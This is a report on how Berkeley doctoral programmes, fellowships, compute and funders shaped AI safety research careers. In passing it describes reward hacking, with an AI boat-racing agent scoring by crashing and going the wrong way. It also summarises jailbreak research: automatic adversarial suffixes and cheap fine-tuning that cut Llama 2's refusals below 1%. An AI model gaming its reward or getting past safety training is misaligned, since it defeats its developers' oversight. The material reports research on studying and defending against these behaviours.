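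Andy Zou was the fourth of seven authors on MMLU. He also worked with Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt on a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. He earned his first degrees at Berkeley and went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he was first author of a well-known paper on automatically finding strings of characters that get a chatbot to answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. He also led the CAIS papers on representation engineering and circuit breakers, and co-founded Gray Swan AI, the company in which Hendrycks invested.

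Benchmarks are good projects for junior researchers because much of the work, such as finding thousands of questions, checking the answers and running the models, requires care but not a doctorate. The danger is that students may collect questions and learn little about research. Kadavath and Zou clearly learned more than that, but they are two successful examples, and nobody has published what became of the other students who helped.

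Hendrycks, himself a doctoral student, was first author of these papers and seems to have organised much of the work, so the undergraduates' closest supervisor may have been another student. He took the practice much further at CAIS. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) lists the organising team first, then a large number of people who contributed questions. This credit rewards a useful contribution, but writing a few exam questions provides much less research experience than Kadavath or Zou had.

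Several of the six had published before they began their doctorates, and only some of that early training took place at Berkeley. Hendrycks wrote two influential papers in Chicago as an undergraduate. In 2012, a year before he finished his bachelor's degree, Carlini was first author of a study of browser extension security with Wagner and Adrienne Porter Felt, whom he later thanked for mentoring him. Burns appears to have worked on both MMLU and MATH before he started his doctorate. Wallace had published on attacks against language models by 2019, the year he came to Berkeley.

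### Where the statistics and security lines met

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published in September 2021, combined Steinhardt's research on unusual data with the security groups' research on attackers. All four authors had a Berkeley connection. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, did his doctorate there on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

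Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare but severe risks. They concentrated on problems that might get worse as models became more capable. They divided the work into four areas:

- **Robustness** means building models that withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events. A self-driving car, for example, must recognise a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, and ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
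- **Monitoring** means detecting misuse, checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, and finding abilities or hidden behaviour that its developers did not expect.
- **Alignment** means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even when the values are hard to write down.
- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, for example by defending computers against attack and helping governments make better decisions in a crisis.

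Steinhardt's and Carlini's interests overlap most clearly on robustness, where the paper covers both rare events and deliberate attacks. The four researchers suggested that training a model against worst-case attacks might also help it cope with accidents. They also thought that research on attacks had focused too much on tiny changes to images. Someone disguising malware, for example, doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it.

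Carlini's kind of testing is also relevant to reward hacking, one of Steinhardt's main interests, though this link between security and alignment is less obvious. Developers often train one neural network to score the behaviour of another, because nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Training then rewards the second network for exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. A system that exploits flaws in its own reward acts much like an attacker exploiting flaws in a classifier.

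Hendrycks and colleagues argued that researchers should start early, citing a 1984 estimate that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a study of aircraft acquisition and may not apply to AI models, which developers can often retrain and restrict after release.

The paper also warned that models trained for hacking could make attacks much easier, and it asked researchers to work on clearly defensive uses such as finding and fixing faults in software. Carlini's work with Anthropic's models in 2026 was of this kind, though by then it was harder to call any such use clearly defensive.

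Burns and Dietterich were among those who gave feedback on the paper. Hendrycks reused it as the last main chapter of his dissertation, where only robustness and alignment kept their own sections. The paper now appears on CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page, although he and his co-authors wrote it before CAIS existed.

### Fellowships and freedom

Five of the six students held a fellowship from outside the university, and Hendrycks credited two on his Berkeley home page. Carlini, the sixth, did not mention one in his acknowledgements. Steinhardt was himself a 2012 Hertz Fellow as a doctoral student, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*.

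A student paid from a professor's grant usually has to do research that the grant covers. Hendrycks had two fellowships, including one from the National Science Foundation that provides three years of support and does not tie the student to a particular professor's project. Such support makes it easier to work with two advisers or try a subject that neither has money for.

Hendrycks's work on machine ethics may be an example. He and his co-authors labelled morally important events in hundreds of thousands of lines of source code for text adventure games. Few computer security grants would probably pay for that. But he has not said that the project depended on his fellowships, and EECS promises to support its students anyway. The fellowships probably gave him more freedom to choose projects without determining which ones he chose.

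Open Philanthropy, which supported Hendrycks and Burns, and the Future of Life Institute, which supported Jones, wanted more people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Apple, which supported Wallace, and Facebook, which supported Wei, had commercial reasons to know promising researchers, but both fellows went to OpenAI after their doctorates.

### How the cases differ

Hendrycks's doctorate had almost every feature described above. He had two advisers and two fellowships, produced a series of benchmarks and worked with several junior co-authors. He is probably the closest example of a "Berkeley model" of training for AI safety. Carlini had one adviser and did his most important work by attacking other people's work. Wei spent most of his doctorate on algorithms and economics, and Burns probably left without a degree.

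They also chose their subjects at different times. Hendrycks had chosen safety before he arrived. Carlini spent his first few years on what he later called "fairly mundane" computer security, and changed direction as machine learning became more important. Wei published *Jailbroken* in the year he finished his doctorate. An adviser can help a student who arrives with a firm interest to improve a research plan, but Wagner had to let Carlini move into a field that had little to do with his earlier work.

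Some of the most productive collaborations began outside the two groups. In 2017 Anish Athalye, then at MIT, was working on a defence and emailed Carlini to ask him to break it. Carlini did, and the two realised that the attack would work on other defences, which led to their prize-winning paper with Wagner. No supervisor had planned the project, though Athalye wrote to Carlini because of a skill Carlini had learned at Berkeley.

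There is no sign that Steinhardt, Wagner and Song agreed on a common programme. Carlini attributes much of his success to luck, because he happened to be one of the few security researchers studying machine learning when it became important. He believes he is better at breaking image defences now than a decade ago, but that doing so would no longer win him awards because researchers have thoroughly explored the problem.

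## Whether the training or the choice of students explains the careers

Measuring how often a doctorate under Steinhardt, Wagner or Song leads to AI safety would require counting everyone the three professors have trained since about 2018, but public records allow only a partial count.

### A partial count

*Ph.D. Dissertations*, a list on the database site ODBMS.org, gives the advisers for 48 Berkeley dissertations from 2026. Steinhardt advised one of the students, Alexander Pan, who wrote about misalignment in AI agents. Wagner and Vern Paxson advised Julien Piet, who wrote about detecting misuse of internet systems. Song advised none of them. The list does not include jobs. It also omits Zane's statistics dissertation from the same year, so it may also omit students whom Steinhardt supervised in his home department.

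Earlier years are harder to cover. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Dawn Xiaodong Song* lists three of her students, all of whom finished at Carnegie Mellon by 2010. Academic Tree's page *Dawn Song* lists five who finished at Berkeley between 2011 and 2014. Neither page includes Hendrycks, whose committee she co-chaired in 2022.

Fellowship announcements and personal pages add a few more names, bringing the count to twelve people who were doctoral students of at least one of the three professors in 2018 or later and have probably left.

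| Work after Berkeley | Former students | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Hendrycks, Burns, Wallace, Jones | 4 |
| Other AI work | Carlini, Wei, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Frances Ding | 4 |
| University faculty | Grant Ho | 1 |
| Unclear | Meena Jagadeesan, Pan, Piet | 3 |

The classification uses a later job for Denain, Ding and Ho, and the first job for everyone else. Four of the nine people with known jobs went into AI safety, or five if Carlini's research at Google on attacking models counts. Without Carlini, the total for all twelve is between four and seven, depending on what Jagadeesan, Pan and Piet did.

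These proportions are almost certainly too high, because six of the nine are the prominent cases. The other three did something else. Ho, a security researcher advised by Wagner and Paxson, became a professor at the University of Chicago. Denain studied statistics under Steinhardt and, according to Epoch AI's *Jean-Stanislas Denain*, is now a senior researcher at the non-profit, which tracks AI trends. His case is borderline because people who worry about AI risk use Epoch's figures heavily.

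Ding became a machine learning scientist at the drug company Genentech, according to The Org's *Frances Ding*, a business profile that still describes her as a doctoral student. She had a biology degree from Harvard, and at Berkeley she and Steinhardt studied bias in models of proteins. Steinhardt also advised Hendrycks and Jones, but Ding's job fits what she had studied before she met him.

A full count would require checking the title page of every statistics and EECS dissertation from 2018 to 2025 and tracing each graduate. It would probably include more professors and more engineers with ordinary jobs, because neither group appears often in announcements from AI safety funders.

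### Students who arrived with the interest

Hendrycks is the clearest example of someone who chose AI safety before he chose an adviser. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a blog profile, reports that he met Bastian Stern through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him to go into AI because work on its safety might greatly reduce existential risk. The profile is a weak source, but it agrees with Hendrycks's own account that he had settled on safety by 2016. He enrolled at Berkeley in 2018, a year before Steinhardt joined the faculty, so he probably did not go there for Steinhardt.

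The evidence for Burns is better because it was written down at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, from April of that year, describes him as an incoming doctoral student who wants AI systems to be trustworthy and aligned with human values, so he had stated the aim of his later research before his first term. He also knew his future adviser, Steinhardt. Besides MMLU, ML Anthology lists two 2021 papers by Burns and Steinhardt, one on making image models robust and one, with Hendrycks and others, on teaching AI shared human values.

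That early collaboration makes it harder to separate the effect of the training from the choice of students. Steinhardt had seen Burns's work before becoming his adviser, so they probably chose each other. But Burns may also have picked up some of his interest in alignment from working with Berkeley researchers, in which case his training began before his doctorate.

Fellowship profiles may also overstate students' interest in AI's long-term impact, because Open Philanthropy picked its fellows partly for that interest and applicants had a reason to emphasise it. In 2020 it chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants, and two of them, Hendrycks and Ding, were Steinhardt's students. Ding met the same criterion as Hendrycks but went to a drug company.

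All four Berkeley students in the 2020 and 2021 classes were Steinhardt's students or about to work with him. The other two were Burns and Jagadeesan. Jagadeesan studies the incentives that automated decisions create, and Moritz Hardt and Michael I. Jordan also advised her. Steinhardt probably attracted students with the interests this funder wanted, and his students probably also learned to describe their work in those terms.

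The pattern has continued among Song's students. Samyak Jain, a doctoral student of Song and Stuart Russell, had already interned in an AI safety laboratory at Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Samyak Jain*.

### What the training could have changed

An invented example shows why the students' earlier plans matter so much. Suppose a group produces 20 graduates and 12 of them enter AI safety. That looks like a very effective programme. Now suppose that ten of the 12 had meant to work on AI safety when they arrived and would have done so from any good university. The training can then account for at most about two of the careers:

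12 − 10 = 2

The result holds only if all ten would have found work in AI safety after studying elsewhere. Many people intend to enter a field and never get a job in it. If only seven would have found such work from another university, Berkeley made the difference for five graduates. The subtraction also leaves out students who arrived interested in safety and lost that interest, and a thorough evaluation would count them against the programme.

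Even if the answer is two, that counts only changes of direction. Berkeley may have made the other ten better researchers, or let them start useful work years earlier, than if they had studied elsewhere. Hendrycks left Berkeley with co-authors he could hire, and Burns left with a paper that led naturally to his research at OpenAI. Neither would likely have got so far so quickly without Berkeley.

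The evidence that the training itself led to these careers is mixed. It rests on Carlini, Wallace and Wei, who showed no public sign of worrying about an AI catastrophe beforehand. Wallace learned to attack language models at Berkeley and went to OpenAI to defend them, as one would expect if the training shaped his career. Wei, however, went from studying jailbreaks to improving models' reasoning. Carlini learned the relevant skills during his doctorate, but he turned to long-term risks only about seven years after he graduated, because of the progress of AI.

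Lisa Dunlap's career suggests that a research group can influence people who are not official members. Her advisers were Joseph Gonzalez and Trevor Darrell, so a count of Steinhardt's group based on advisers would miss her, but she wrote two papers with him on describing in words the differences between sets of images or between language models. Her dissertation was about diagnosing how models behave, and she left for Anthropic in 2026.

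### Nearby money and employers

OpenAI, Anthropic and CAIS are all across the bay in San Francisco. Truthful AI, a safety non-profit run by Owain Evans, has offices in Berkeley and expects to hire some of its research fellows permanently (*Owain Evans*). Evans had written a 2022 paper on forecasting with Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song, so the professors, the former students and people at the local non-profits knew one another.

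Berkeley also received early funding for AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, arguing that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and work on it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a further $1.45 million in October 2017 for a project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, with four graduate students.

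In December 2019, a few months after he arrived, Steinhardt received a three-year grant of $1,111,000, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Open Philanthropy said the money would let him fund students working on robustness and on how machines can learn human values. His laboratory received another $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for running costs. Song received $330,000 over three years for work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", in Open Philanthropy's words. The five grants total just over $8.5 million.

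Berkeley itself probably did not attract this money. Schmidt Sciences lists Open Philanthropy among Steinhardt's former employers, so he knew the funder before he became a professor, and it might well have supported him at another university. It also funded similar research elsewhere. Robin Jia, a researcher at the University of Southern California, received $320,000 over three years in 2021, almost exactly what Song got, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. CHAI is a better example of a local advantage, because students of other professors could attend its events and work with its members.

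Other Berkeley graduates offer a rough test of how much location matters, since they live near the same companies. BAIR (2026), the university's main AI research laboratory, profiled 37 of that year's doctoral graduates. None had Steinhardt, Wagner or Song as an adviser. Twenty named a particular employer or university as their next step:

- Six were going to developers of large language models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines.
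- Nine were going to other companies, from robotics and self-driving cars to a trading firm.
- Five were going to universities. They included J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, an assistant professor at UCLA, and Haozhi Qi, who listed both a job at Amazon and a faculty post at the University of Chicago.

Only one of the 20, Niklas Lauffer, described his research as AI safety. He studied under Russell and Sanjit Seshia and went to Google DeepMind. Counting Dunlap would make two, and Eve Fleisig, who studies how language models harm different kinds of users, could be a third. So between one and three of these 20 were close to AI safety, compared with four of the nine people with known jobs in the three groups.

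The comparison is biased in favor of Steinhardt, Wagner and Song because their figure includes many famous people and BAIR's does not. Many of the BAIR graduates also worked on robots or medicine, which were unlikely to lead to jobs in AI safety. Still, being near San Francisco seems to help people get into AI companies but to have little effect on whether they choose safety work there.

### Graduates of other universities

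Some people reached similar jobs with very different training. The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken* describes a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team with a Harvard doctorate in systems biology. He works on getting Claude to audit models automatically and detect misalignment, which is similar to Jones's work at Berkeley. The founder of Anthropic's societal impacts team has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from New York University. A Berkeley-style doctorate is therefore not required, though two examples cannot show how many biologists tried for such jobs and failed.

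Ethan Perez is a closer comparison for Burns. As a doctoral student at New York University, he was in the same 2020 fellowship class as Hendrycks and wanted to develop algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot, nearly the same problem Burns later worked on. Perez also went on to do safety research at Anthropic, without training from Steinhardt, Berkeley or its neighbours. This supports the view that interest and ability matter more than the particular group.

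Security training alone does not seem to lead people into AI. UC San Diego's *Security and Cryptography Alumni* lists ten people who finished doctorates there from 2024 to 2026 and gives a destination for nine. Four went to other universities and five to companies such as Qualcomm, the security firm Trail of Bits and Fabric Cryptography. None of the nine joined an AI company or a safety organisation, even though AI companies were hiring heavily in those years.

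San Diego's group covers a lot of cryptography and ordinary computer security, so it is not a fair comparison for students who attacked neural networks. It is more useful as a rough guide to what Wagner's and Song's other students may have done. A better comparison would be a group elsewhere that specialises in adversarial machine learning, with a complete list of its graduates and their jobs.

### Data that would separate the explanations

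Universities already hold the most useful evidence, because doctoral applicants usually describe their research plans in writing before any professor there has supervised them. Berkeley could use those statements to identify applicants who already cared about AI safety, then compare the later careers of those who enrolled with the careers of those it admitted who went elsewhere. Both groups would have met Berkeley's admission standard and started with similar plans.

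To continue the invented example, suppose that 12 of the 20 students who came to Berkeley entered AI safety, compared with nine of 20 similar applicants who went elsewhere. Berkeley would then seem to account for about three careers. But a difference of three between two groups of 20 could easily be chance, so the university would have to combine many years of admissions or join with other universities. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because someone with an especially strong interest in safety might choose Berkeley for that reason, and an application statement would not fully show how strong that interest was.

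This comparison would also mix the effect of the training with that of the location. To separate them, Berkeley could compare these students with others who arrived with the same plans but worked under other professors there. Both groups would have had the same companies, funders and CHAI nearby, so any remaining difference would point to the advisers or to how the advisers picked their students.

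Open Philanthropy could run a similar comparison with the 397 people who applied for its 2021 fellowship. The applicants who narrowly missed out had probably expressed much the same interest as the winners, so comparing the two groups' careers would show what the money and the fellowship's community added. Some of those who missed out presumably did their doctorates at Berkeley.

In any of these comparisons, researchers would have to match people by graduation year. When Carlini graduated in 2018, CAIS and OpenAI's superalignment team did not exist, and a new PhD graduate who wanted to work on AI safety had few places to apply. When Wei and Jones left Berkeley, several companies were competing to hire such graduates. Researchers who simply compared earlier and later graduates could therefore mistake the effect of a changing job market for the effect of a professor's teaching.

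## What universities and funders can take from these careers

Universities and funders must decide what to pay for before anyone has run comparisons like these. They can support doctoral students, short fellowships, computers or courses, and try to keep experienced researchers on campus. The Berkeley careers are relevant to all of these choices, but most of the careers began before short AI safety programmes grew large and before AI companies started to automate their own research.

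### Is a doctorate still worth the time?

Adam Gleave, a Berkeley graduate who runs the non-profit FAR.AI, thinks newcomers to AI safety undervalue the doctorate. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) argue that the field is short of research leads who can think up a line of research, pick out the best ideas and decide how to respond to results. They estimate that learning these skills takes about five years, in large part because feedback is slow. Testing one idea can take six months. A good adviser can often tell straight away that an idea will fail and explain why, so a student who brings a new idea every week gets far more practice at judging ideas than someone who works alone.

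Junior employees get less practice choosing projects because senior staff usually choose them. But Gleave thinks someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer would learn faster on a strong company team than in a doctorate, and that a doctorate is of limited use to managers and communicators.

Companies seem to value the skill he describes. In June 2026, when several famous researchers changed employers within days, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that the companies prized people with judgement about which ideas to pursue, even while trying to automate research. But these researchers had also run enormous experiments, experience that few universities could have given them.

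*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues the opposite. It says that machine learning employers want proof of good work and care little about degrees, that a supervisor with many students may know little about any one student's topic, and that a PhD takes three to seven years. Burns moved to OpenAI, probably without a doctorate, which supports the first point, but he was already known for research he had done as a doctoral student.

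In the discussion below Gleave's post, one commenter argued that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Someone replied that much of this was true, but that even a mediocre programme drills in basic habits, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. They added that safety research by people without such training often lacks all of these.

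Time is the harder objection. Suppose that a researcher's work matters only until AI can replace human researchers, and that the chance of this happening is the same every year. Let h be the number of years within which it is as likely as not to happen. Someone who spends five years in training and does nothing useful meanwhile comes out ahead only if the training multiplies the value of their later work by more than

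2^(5/h)

If h is ten years, the doctorate has to make the researcher about 1.4 times as productive to be worthwhile, which is easy to believe. If h is two years, it has to make them about 5.7 times as productive. One participant in the discussion thought a doctorate might plausibly triple the quality of someone's research. On that estimate, it is worthwhile when h is longer than about three years.

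The formula undervalues the doctorate because it counts the student years as worthless. Burns, Jones, Wallace and Wei all published research on the failures of language models as students. If a student's work is half as useful as it would have been elsewhere, the required gain for an h of two years falls from 5.7 to 3.3, which is still a lot to expect from a degree. Axios reported that by June 2026 many people in the industry expected models to start improving on their own soon. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to skip the doctorate, but people who expect another decade or more of human research have good reason to do one.

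Few people are sure which group they belong to, but they can apply without committing to enrol. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends applying even to people who have just finished a short safety programme, because the job market is very competitive and a doctorate is usually better than independent research. Universities admit students on a fixed schedule, so someone who misses the winter deadline may have to wait almost two years to start.

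### What the short programmes have produced

MATS is the best-documented alternative. It lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online, with mentors from companies, non-profits and governments. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 75% then continue for another six to twelve months with full funding, so most fellows spend about nine to fifteen months in the programme.

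By the start of 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. About 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. MATS also says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but in another announcement it limits that figure to people who finished before 2025, which leaves out the large recent cohorts.

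Anthropic's programme has grown faster. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. By the autumn of 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and the standard term had fallen to four months. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing, and fellows also receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

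More than 65% of the fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join Anthropic full-time. In an earlier job advertisement, Anthropic said that over 40% had received an offer. Because some people decline offers, the lower figure does not show that the programme has become less successful.

Fellows can influence a company's products quickly. One developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards for its ASL-3 models, which it considers dangerous enough to need stricter protection. Others demonstrated subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They trained one model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences, and a second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The effect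 occurred only when both models started from the same base model.

These results are impressive, but the programmes choose their fellows so carefully that they would have successful alumni even if they taught them nothing. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out some applications and scored the rest against a rubric. About 600 people in the empirical track reached the stage where mentors chose fellows, and around one applicant in 18 received an offer.

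MATS also asked its alumni in 2025 what had helped them. Better research skills had the most mentions, with 32, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three all concern getting noticed, and together they were mentioned more than twice as often as skills. MATS warns that its 123 respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni, and it treats the survey as an upper limit on its impact.

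Not every MATS alumnus stays in safety. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on an earlier survey, lists two people who had gone to Anthropic to work on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, although one of them described the job as alignment work too.

Four months may not be enough to produce a research lead. At Anthropic, mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. This teaches fellows to carry out good research but gives them less practice in finding problems nobody has thought of. A short fellowship therefore suits someone with strong technical skills who needs a first project and an introduction to employers. It seems less able to replace the years a doctoral student has for trying out ideas and dropping most of them.

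### Computers, models and courses

University researchers often cannot afford to run large models, so the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up a computing cluster for them. It has 256 A100 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and a team that supports users. Safety researchers can use it for free, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster*.

Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, so it needs two of these GPUs just to answer questions and several more for further training. A student with one good graphics card could not load it without compressing it.

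The Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started* explains that students cannot apply to use its computing cluster themselves; the professor who leads the laboratory has to contact the cluster's administrators. The center now takes new outside applications only from researchers who hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. It refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for suitable topics.

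Several Berkeley researchers have used the cluster. Alexander Pan, Steinhardt's student, used it with Hendrycks and others to work on a benchmark with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, including whether an AI agent deceives people or seeks power. Wagner and his colleagues used the cluster to research ways of detecting Android malware and finding flaws in source code. Andy Zou's 2023 paper on automatic jailbreaks, which Carlini co-wrote, also relied on it.

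Researchers elsewhere showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could bring the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 below 1%. Another team found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. Neither project required building a leading model from scratch, and a modest computing cluster is most useful for this kind of work.

CAIS's cluster is tiny by company standards. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 H100s, which are newer and faster than CAIS's chips. CAIS's GPUs would together draw about 100 kilowatts at their limit of 400 watts each. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, almost 300,000 times as much, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The comparison is rough, since a data centre also needs power for cooling, but no plausible grant would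 close the gap. Other universities are no better off. Stanford's cluster for researchers at its AI institute has 40 H100s, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*.

Steinhardt's laboratory has had more funding for compute than most. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster that his group would share with CHAI, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). A second grant, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025), provides $2,587,634 over another three years. The second grant comes to about $860,000 a year for the professor, his students and other Berkeley researchers, which is about what Anthropic would budget for five fellows working all year.

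The National Science Foundation (NSF) spreads its help more widely through NAIRR, a shared computing pilot that has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

Money solves only part of the problem, because companies do not sell everything a researcher may need. A paying customer can send prompts to a closed model but usually cannot read its activations, see its training data or test the company's internal versions. Burns, for example, could experiment on the GPT-4 family only after he joined OpenAI. Open-weight models are now good enough for much safety research, but they are less useful for testing whether a particular company's safeguards work.

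Courses cost much less than computer chips. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers a technical course on machine learning safety and a broader one, AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, which shares its title with Hendrycks's introductory textbook. CAIS says the broader course has trained more than 1,000 people. CAIS also offers an online introduction on Coursera and a three-month fellowship on AI's effects on society.

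These courses could help with a weakness Gleave sees in the doctorate. It teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would make AI safer, unless people around them care about that. Berkeley students could learn this from their advisers or at CHAI, but a student at a university with no safety researchers might learn it only from a course. However, CAIS's figure counts the people trained, not those who went on to work in the field.

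### Does industry drain the universities?

None of the six former Berkeley students became a professor. By comparison, Stanford HAI counted 442 new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, of whom 288 (65%) went to industry and 145 took academic jobs. In 2022, 77% went to industry.

The change came almost entirely from growth in academic jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of graduates entering academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number going to industry barely moved, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain". The evidence is good for new graduates, but the figures cover all of AI and do not separate permanent posts from temporary ones. They also exclude departures of established professors, and losing one of them matters more than losing a new graduate.

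One professor can matter a great deal. Steinhardt advised at least eight of the students named in this report. When a professor like him leaves, the university also loses the students he would have advised next, and a new assistant professor would need years to advise as many. Steinhardt has kept his post at Berkeley while running Transluce, but that job leaves him less time to discuss ideas with first-year students.

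Universities may lose more people to immigration policy than to the companies. In 2024, 55% of people who earned US doctorates in AI software subjects were not US residents. Stanford HAI expects fewer foreign graduates in the coming years because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment.

The best argument against worrying about a drain of researchers to companies is that they can change a model there before the public uses it. This was Carlini's main reason for choosing Anthropic, and OpenAI has put Wallace's work on ranking instructions into its products. A university group that found a weakness in a company's model could publish it, but would have to rely on the company to fix it. Researchers may also keep teaching after they join companies. Anthropic's advertisement named Carlini among the possible mentors for its fellows.

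That reply is convincing for a single researcher but weaker for the field as a whole. The first few people who join a company's safety team may change its models a lot, while the fiftieth probably changes them much less. The company also decides what its staff may publish, and its fellowship mainly teaches the subjects it cares about. Somebody still has to train the next group of researchers and check the companies' claims from outside.

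### Who pays, and who can afford to disagree

Every employer limits independence in some way. Carlini left Google DeepMind because publishing had become too hard. CAIS was free to condemn Anthropic by name, but non-profits need donors, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI provide more than a third of Transluce's revenue. Government work carries legal authority, yet Burns lasted only four days at CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks steadier, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though it too depends on the companies for that access.

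A professor with tenure can publish an unwelcome result and keep their salary, but they still need grants for students, assistants and computers, and much of that money comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026, according to estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The 2025 figure is nearly three quarters of all the giving the bulletin lists for that year. These figures are partly guesses and some money may be counted twice, but no other funder on the list gave nearly as much.

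Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50% (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). The grants below are the main recent ones open to universities.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Computing for Steinhardt's laboratory | $2.6 million over three years | May 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety research | About $40 million in total | No fixed deadline |
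| Schmidt Sciences | Safety science | $10 million in 27 grants | 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, per project | Applications closed May 2026 |
| UK AISI and partners | Alignment research | £27 million for 60 projects | Awards announced February 2026 |
| TRAILS, an institute backed by the NSF | Trustworthy AI | Over $515,000 for five teams | August 2026 |

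The $40 million figure comes from Granted AI, a directory of grants, which also reports that Coefficient Giving would spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. The five awards from TRAILS (2026) average about $100,000, enough to start a project but too little to support a group.

Schmidt Sciences attaches more conditions to its grants than most funders. It pays indirect costs, which cover buildings, electricity and administration, only up to 10% of the research budget. Large American universities often charge more than 50%, so the cap leaves more of the money for researchers but requires the university to find the rest elsewhere. For its larger grants, the foundation favours projects that are clearly a main focus for the professor in charge, which could count against someone who also runs a non-profit.

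Its list of common mistakes matters for anyone hoping to imitate Hendrycks. Proposals for benchmarks usually fail if they don't explain why a score would predict how a model behaves in practice. MMLU became famous without having to meet that standard, but a student who proposes another large exam for language models now will probably have a harder time.

University research grants can also come from company money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the British fund's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to establish the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A shared fund gives each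 company less influence over a researcher, since no company chooses the grant recipients alone, but a professor might still wonder what the donors as a group would like to see.

The money can also disappear. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of alignment grants. UK AISI now says on its page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Most of these awards last no more than three years, well short of a whole doctorate. A professor who uses such a grant to take on a student has to trust that another will follow.

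Non-profits can use new funding faster than university groups. FAR.AI can hire engineers at once, whereas a university group has to wait for the next admissions round. FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), three times what Schmidt Sciences awarded to its 27 projects that year.

### Four measures

Universities could let doctoral students take up to a year away for a company, government or non-profit post and guarantee them a funded place on their return. Berkeley does not currently guarantee readmission. A four-month fellowship would fit into such a break. The main objection is that many students would never come back. An Anthropic fellow's weekly stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, so returning to a student's pay would be hard. Professors would have to hold places open for people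 who had already decided to leave.

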